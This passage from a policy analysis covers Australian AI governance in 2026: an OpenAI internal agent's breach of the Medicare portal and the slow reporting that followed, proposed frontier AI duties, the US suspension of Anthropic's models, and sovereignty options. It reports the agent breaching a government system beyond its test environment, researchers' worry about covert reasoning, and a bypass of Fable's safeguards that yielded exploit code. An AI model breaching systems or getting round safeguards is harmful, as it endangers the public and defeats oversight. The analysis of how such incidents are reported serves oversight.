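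Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out the dates up to the middle of September:

- **19 June:** The agent breaches the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after looking back through a very large number of agent runs.
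- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the vulnerability.

The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Albanese disclosed it on 24 September, while in New York for the United Nations, and called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the breach may have compromised three other government systems. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company should have alerted the authorities immediately, before it knew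 every detail.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The government's delay was much shorter, but it would still have mattered if an agent had been doing serious damage.

### Reporting incidents or slowing development

The Interpreter returned to the breach on 12 October with *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*. The article argued that the useful question was how quickly people could detect an incident, establish what had happened and "tell the people who need to respond", not whether AI had escaped human control. It recommended building the capacity to do those things instead of waiting for a slowdown in AI development.

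Several heads of AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the industry's ability to control them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The writer considered a slowdown very unlikely because the American and Chinese governments had both dismissed the idea. Beijing saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and President Trump feared losing ground to China.

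That is a reasonable prediction about a worldwide slowdown, but it does not show that a slowdown would be a bad idea, and it does not rule out narrower limits. For instance, a government could act without the agreement of every other country to require a company to pass a security test before giving an experimental agent access to the internet.

People who want limits can also point out that a report comes after the event. The Medicare breach seems to have done little direct harm, so the authorities could still learn from it three months later. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems, even a report within the hour would be too late for some patients. AI safety researchers also worry that agents will learn to reason covertly and become harder to align, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Detection would then become less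 reliable as it became more important. OpenAI had already taken weeks to find an incident in its own test records.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, instead blamed the recent failures on faulty testing environments, which he said developers could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. He suggested that the United States Congress create an incident-reporting regime. If he is right, better engineering would prevent many incidents even at the current pace of development. Reports would help show whether he is right, since a regulator could see how many incidents came from poor containment and how many from models defeating good containment.

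The article in The Interpreter had Australia's priorities about right. The companies leading AI development are mostly American and Chinese, and Canberra cannot slow them down by itself. But it can make reporting a condition of doing business in Australia and ensure that somebody acts on the reports. The Strategist had already published a call for an Australian plan for AI incidents, which cited China's decision in February 2025 to list AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan.

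The article was too hard on Services Australia in one respect. According to the article, staff opened OpenAI's email five days after receiving it, but the documents tabled in November show that they saw it the day after it arrived and confirmed the fault four days later. The larger failure was that OpenAI reported an incident of this kind to a public tip-off address, and no law required it to do otherwise.

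### The rapid review and the November proposals

PM&C began a rapid review on the day of Albanese's disclosure. The review's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, reporting arrangements and penalties were adequate for cyber incidents involving AI, and said the review would inform the Australian Standards for AI. In July the standards had mainly covered data centres and creative work, and the breach gave the government a reason to widen them.

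On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but the government did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The third recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents by agents. Others concerned criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. By accepting the third recommendation, the government committed only to considering mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations contained no reporting rule or start date.

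In a second announcement that day, Albanese promised legislation for a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also listed risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), there would be six duties in all, applying to developers of the most technologically advanced models.

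| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Standards, July 2026 | Frontier duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI; developers of general-purpose models | Large data centres; companies training AI on Australian creative work | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Testing, human oversight, a way to challenge decisions, conformity assessment | Power, water and location; artists' control of their work | Independent evaluation, security, risk assessment, incident notification |
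| Effect on the CV scanner | Developer tests it before sale; employer handles complaints | None specific to hiring | None specific to hiring |
| Position in early December 2026 | Government abandoned them in December 2025 | Bill expected in early 2027 | Legislation expected in 2027 |

The November duties are narrower than the guardrails but in some ways stricter. In 2024 the department left open whether developers could assess themselves, but Albanese now wanted independent evaluation. The plan for a dedicated regulator also departs from the government's earlier position. Ayres relied on existing laws in December 2025, and Charlton still defended the use of existing regulators in July.

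How much a reporting duty achieves will depend on when the reporting period starts. If the law had given OpenAI three days from discovering the breach, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. That deadline would not have shortened the weeks before discovery, so the law would also need to make companies monitor their agents. Early reports will also contain mistakes, and a company would need to correct its first report as it learned more. In its September email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the account in The Interpreter after the October hearing listed credentials among the things the agent had viewed.

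The agent in the Medicare case was also an internal one, so a regulator that evaluated only released products would have missed it. Albanese's promise of security controls throughout development seems intended to cover such models, but an Australian regulator would still need the power to check a test that a foreign company runs overseas, and probably another government's cooperation.

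## Reliance on American AI and cooperation with other countries, 2025 and 2026

On 2 October 2025, two months before he criticised Ayres's speech, Ian Gribble published *Australia's AI choice* in The Interpreter. According to its standfirst, Australians who adopt AI built to foreign specifications "tacitly accept an invisible leash". Gribble argued that companies and governments build their own assumptions about privacy, bias, autonomy and control into AI systems, and that Australia imports those assumptions with the systems. He wanted Australia to write its own guidelines for AI development because he doubted that anyone could retrofit "Australian values" to a finished product.

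Gribble was asking for Australian guidelines on AI, though Conffab (2025), a technology site that reposted part of the article, presented it as a question about whether Australia should invest in its own models. Guidelines would be cheaper, and a country can set rules for a product without making it, as Australia does for cars. But a carmaker can fit different parts for one market, while an AI company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. The company might change the model's instructions for Australia, but it would be unlikely to retrain the model for a country of about 28 million people. Guidelines also wouldn't help if the supplier cut off access, as happened in June 2026.

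### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received an order to stop any foreign national from using either one. According to Fortune (2026), the US Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls.

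The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

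The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

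The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

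Australian writers often named the episode after Mythos, but the public had only ever had access to Fable. Access to the restricted models was already slow. Australia had waited two months for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney. The Strategist reported in *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, did negotiate access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities.

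The alliance did not protect Australia. The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* noted that Canberra had spent years negotiating exemptions from American export controls under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. Those exemptions were for military hardware and technical data, and did not obviously cover a commercial model running in an American data centre. In the article's view, Washington had not meant to cut off an ally. It had written a rule based on citizenship, which AI companies seldom know about their customers.

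The order did little practical damage, because other models could do most of the same work. It followed an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Australia therefore has reason to plan for restrictions on any American frontier model.

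### Bargaining power and AI agency

The Interpreter published *Power, dilution and the AI chokepoint* while the models were still offline. The writer thought most countries could not hope to compete at the frontier and should instead try to stop any one country from dominating it. Governments can regulate the AI companies in their own territory, but nobody can enforce rules between governments, so a country that loses access to a model has no recourse. The writer argued that even a well-meaning power that developed artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can do, "would leave everyone else's sovereignty conditional".

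AI depends on chips, data centres, energy and the materials that go into them. The proposed remedy is for Australia to work with like-minded countries and use its minerals and large renewable energy potential to win a place in that supply chain. An ambitious step would be a global AI treaty that also shared out the profits.

To show where Australia already has influence, the writer used a measure from the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) defines AI agency as a country's power to shape its AI future, whether or not it owns the technology. Assessors work through 103 capabilities, grouped in six layers:

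1. They rate how mature the country is in each capability.
2. They rate its sovereignty over that capability, considering how far it controls it, how well it manages foreign partnerships, whether it has alternatives, and whether it has an advantage over others.
3. They judge how scarce the capability is worldwide.
4. They combine the three into an agency score, which measures national competitive advantage.

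Because of the third step, a country that was as capable and independent in refining a rare mineral as in running data centres would score higher for the mineral.

Australia scored high for agency in 8 of the 103 capabilities in the 2025 assessment. The Interpreter article named critical minerals and specialised datasets as strong areas, and said gaps remained in computing infrastructure, data management and "a handful of other capabilities". That summary is generous, since 95 capabilities fell short of a high score. But the count alone is not very informative. The Tech Policy Design Institute does not expect a country to lead in everything, and one capability that others cannot do without may be worth more than many ordinary ones.

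The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), published three days after the order, questioned whether agency was the right thing to measure. The writer called the report well structured but thought the order raised a different problem, whether Australia could manage when another government denied it access. American sanctions had recently halted parts of the International Criminal Court's work in a similar way. The agency measure does address this danger by taking account of control and alternatives, but a high score for minerals would not keep a hospital's software running if the hospital lost access to its AI model.

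Withholding minerals would also take longer to have an effect. Anthropic cut off its users within hours, but a halt in mineral shipments might take months to affect a chipmaker with stocks in hand. It would hurt Australian miners and probably help China. Jersey Lee and Andrew Goledzinowski, writing in The Interpreter in October 2025, had wanted the allies to work together to break China's hold on rare earths. Minerals would be more useful in a negotiation beforehand, in which Australia offered long-term supply in return for guaranteed access to models.

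If nobody can enforce rules between governments, as the writer argued, nobody could enforce this treaty against the United States or China, which have the least reason to share their profits. The writer also recommended regional diplomacy, which requires less and is easier to start.

### Managed dependence or an Australian model

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* starts from the view that Australia has no credible path to self-sufficiency in frontier AI. It argues that Australia should make its access to American AI more secure, through institutions and through assets that Washington values. This has much in common with the argument about chokepoints, except that the centre wants Australia to get better terms from the United States, not to dilute American power as that writer proposed.

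A shorter commentary from the United States Studies Centre, written as the controls ended, gave the reasons for not competing. By one forecast, training a frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have put billions into domestic AI, and none has built a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones. The centre accepted that such spending gives a country more choice, a backup and more skilled people. It thought performance mattered most in national security, where a weaker model might miss malicious software that a better one would find.

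Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, had described the controls as "teething problems". The centre was more concerned, and quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, who expected the United States to end up licensing AI models informally, "with no consistent rules". It said Australia should therefore ask for allies to have priority, or for a tiered system in which national security agencies and vetted organisations could use the most powerful models when the public could not. Britain was reportedly already lobbying for a list of approved countries.

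A tiered system would solve one of the problems with the June order. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of users, but it could check users against a list of organisations, so the Australian Signals Directorate might have kept its access while the two sides argued about the safeguards. A bank or hospital outside the list would still have lost access to the model. Washington could also remove an organisation from the list as abruptly as it issued the order, so access would depend on the administration of the day.

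The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* made the opposite case on 1 July. Australia keeps a fuel reserve because it learned that relying on others' supply was dangerous, but it keeps none of computing power. The writer wanted agencies with the most sensitive data to use a model on Australian servers, under a contract guaranteeing "that no foreign directive can reach the off-switch". The writer complained that the National AI Plan was about how Australians use AI and never considered whether they would be allowed to.

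An American company could not honour that guarantee, because a contract with Canberra does not excuse it from American law. The guarantee would work only if Australia held its own copy of a model and could lawfully run it without the supplier. The centre's objection is that this copy would gradually fall behind the newest models. An older model would be good enough for summarising documents or checking forms, but it might not be for defending a network against an attacker with the newest model. Australia could reasonably want both American models for the hardest work and a weaker one in reserve for essential services. The centre's own remarks about backup are consistent with this.

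Local companies wanted to go further. On 7 October, Hendry (2026) reported in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that technology companies and AI experts had told a Senate committee that Australia should build domestic capability from the ground up, and that the government should buy from Australian suppliers even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Those companies would benefit from the contracts, and the government will find it harder to hold other countries to trade agreements if it sets them aside itself.

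### A second home for Anthropic

Marles preferred to bring an American company to Australia. Australia's relationship with Anthropic began in April 2026 with a memorandum of understanding, the first arrangement signed under the National AI Plan, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*. The memorandum did not spare Australian users in June. Around the start of September, Marles travelled to San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia, citing the country's stability, infrastructure and membership of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

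*Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds*, published in The Interpreter on 21 September, raises the question of what would make such a transplanted capability Australian enough to count as sovereign. It compares the capability with the F-35, the American fighter aircraft that Australia flies. The F-35 needs continual reprogramming, so Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the data it uses on missions. Sovereignty over the aircraft therefore depends partly on continued access to software.

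The writer argued that AI is harder because the product itself keeps changing. Anthropic retires its models, sometimes within months, and customers have to move to the next one. Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model and find six months later that it needed access to the successor. The writer concluded that Australia should negotiate for a continuing place in the development of new models. The comparison is also more worrying because an F-35 that stops receiving updates becomes less effective but can still fly, while a model on a foreign company's servers can stop working the same day.

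The article's title refers to AUSTEO, or Australian Eyes Only, a marking that restricts a document to Australian personnel. If Australia further trained a defence model on years of AUSTEO intelligence, and the model became better at recognising an adversary's submarines, the original files would keep their marking, but the marking would not determine who controls the new skill. That skill would be part of a system that may combine an American model, Australian training data, servers in Australia and updates from Anthropic, and American law would still govern the underlying model.

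Australia could solve part of this by classifying the trained model as well. The government could keep the model's file on its own machines and mark it AUSTEO, and it would have good reason to, since models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. But classification only controls who may see the file. It would not give Australia the right to keep using Anthropic's part of the model, and when Anthropic released a better one, Australia would have to repeat the training on it. The writer is therefore right to emphasise the whole process of development.

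Marles's proposal could bring investment and jobs, and perhaps some influence over the company, but not control over its models. An American company with a data centre in Sydney would still have to obey an American export order and would still decide which uses its own policies allow, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The offer also became harder to accept in November, when Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas.

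### Regional rules

*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published in The Interpreter on 3 September 2026, argued that rivalry between the superpowers had stalled global rules, but that regional blocs such as ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) were moving fast enough for rules to take hold. They would do this through trade agreements, such as those between Australia and Singapore, and the CPTPP, a pact whose members include Australia, Japan, Singapore and Britain.

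A trade agreement is attractive because its members already value it. A government that breaks a trade rule may face a formal dispute and lose access to a market, whereas it loses very little by ignoring a declaration like the one signed in Seoul. ASEAN is a weaker example because, as Faiza Saleem wrote in The Interpreter in September 2025, it works by consensus and through voluntary measures, which let each country choose its own approach. Singapore developed a toolkit for testing AI systems and Malaysia set up a national AI office, but neither binds the other members.

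The September 2026 article acknowledged that regional rules could diverge. The company that makes the CV scanner, for example, might have to pass one bias test in Australia, another in Southeast Asia and a third in the EU. A large company would hire people to handle this, but a small Australian one might give up a market. Governments could avoid much of this by accepting each other's test results, which is easier to arrange than identical laws.

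*Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, published on 24 November, argued that an AI company might ignore one country's conditions but would struggle to ignore a bloc's. It put the combined share of AI capacity in countries outside the United States and China at only 12 per cent, but suggested that wealthy markets such as Australia mattered to companies counting on future growth. Earlier in November the Philippines had declined, for the time being, to sign a deal for new data centres that would operate under American law.

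That refusal shows that a middle power can turn down terms it dislikes, though it may lose the investment. The comparison with social media is less convincing. Australia could regulate those platforms because they wanted to keep their Australian users, and AI companies presumably want the same. But that gives Australia influence only over what companies do in Australia, not over the US Commerce Department. A regional trade agreement would not have stopped the June order either, since the United States belongs to neither ASEAN nor the CPTPP.

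Washington has also offered cooperation through the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), whose foreign ministers agreed in late October to invest more than US$85 million in AI capacity around the Indo-Pacific. Trump made his threat about overseas data centres only weeks later. According to the Lowy Institute article, "access to technology and control over its development are different things", and the Quad money mainly helps with access.

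### Cooperation between safety institutes

The most regular cooperation is technical. Australia belongs to a network that governments launched in November 2024, after the Seoul summit, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name better describes the network's work, which is comparing testing methods and running joint exercises, not making rules. The exercises include those on languages and AI agents that Charlton described in July.

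The AI Safety Institute gained closer partners in May 2026 through agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. Britain's institute has far more money and experience. In the same month, the United States Studies Centre and the foreign affairs and industry departments held a dialogue in Canberra between Australian officials and outside experts as part of *Shaping the future of AI*.

Technical cooperation of this kind does not secure access to models. According to Anthropic, the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost the model in June like everyone else. The institutes could still offer evidence. The United States Studies Centre suggested that independent experts, including Australia's institute, should evaluate a model when someone finds a way around its safeguards, so that governments restrict only what they need to. In June that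 would have meant checking whether the Amazon technique gave attackers anything new. Anthropic said it did not. But British, Canadian and Australian testers could not have used Fable to find out, because the order applied to all foreign nationals. An exemption for allied testers would be a modest request for Canberra to make, and easier for Washington to grant than guaranteed access for a whole country.
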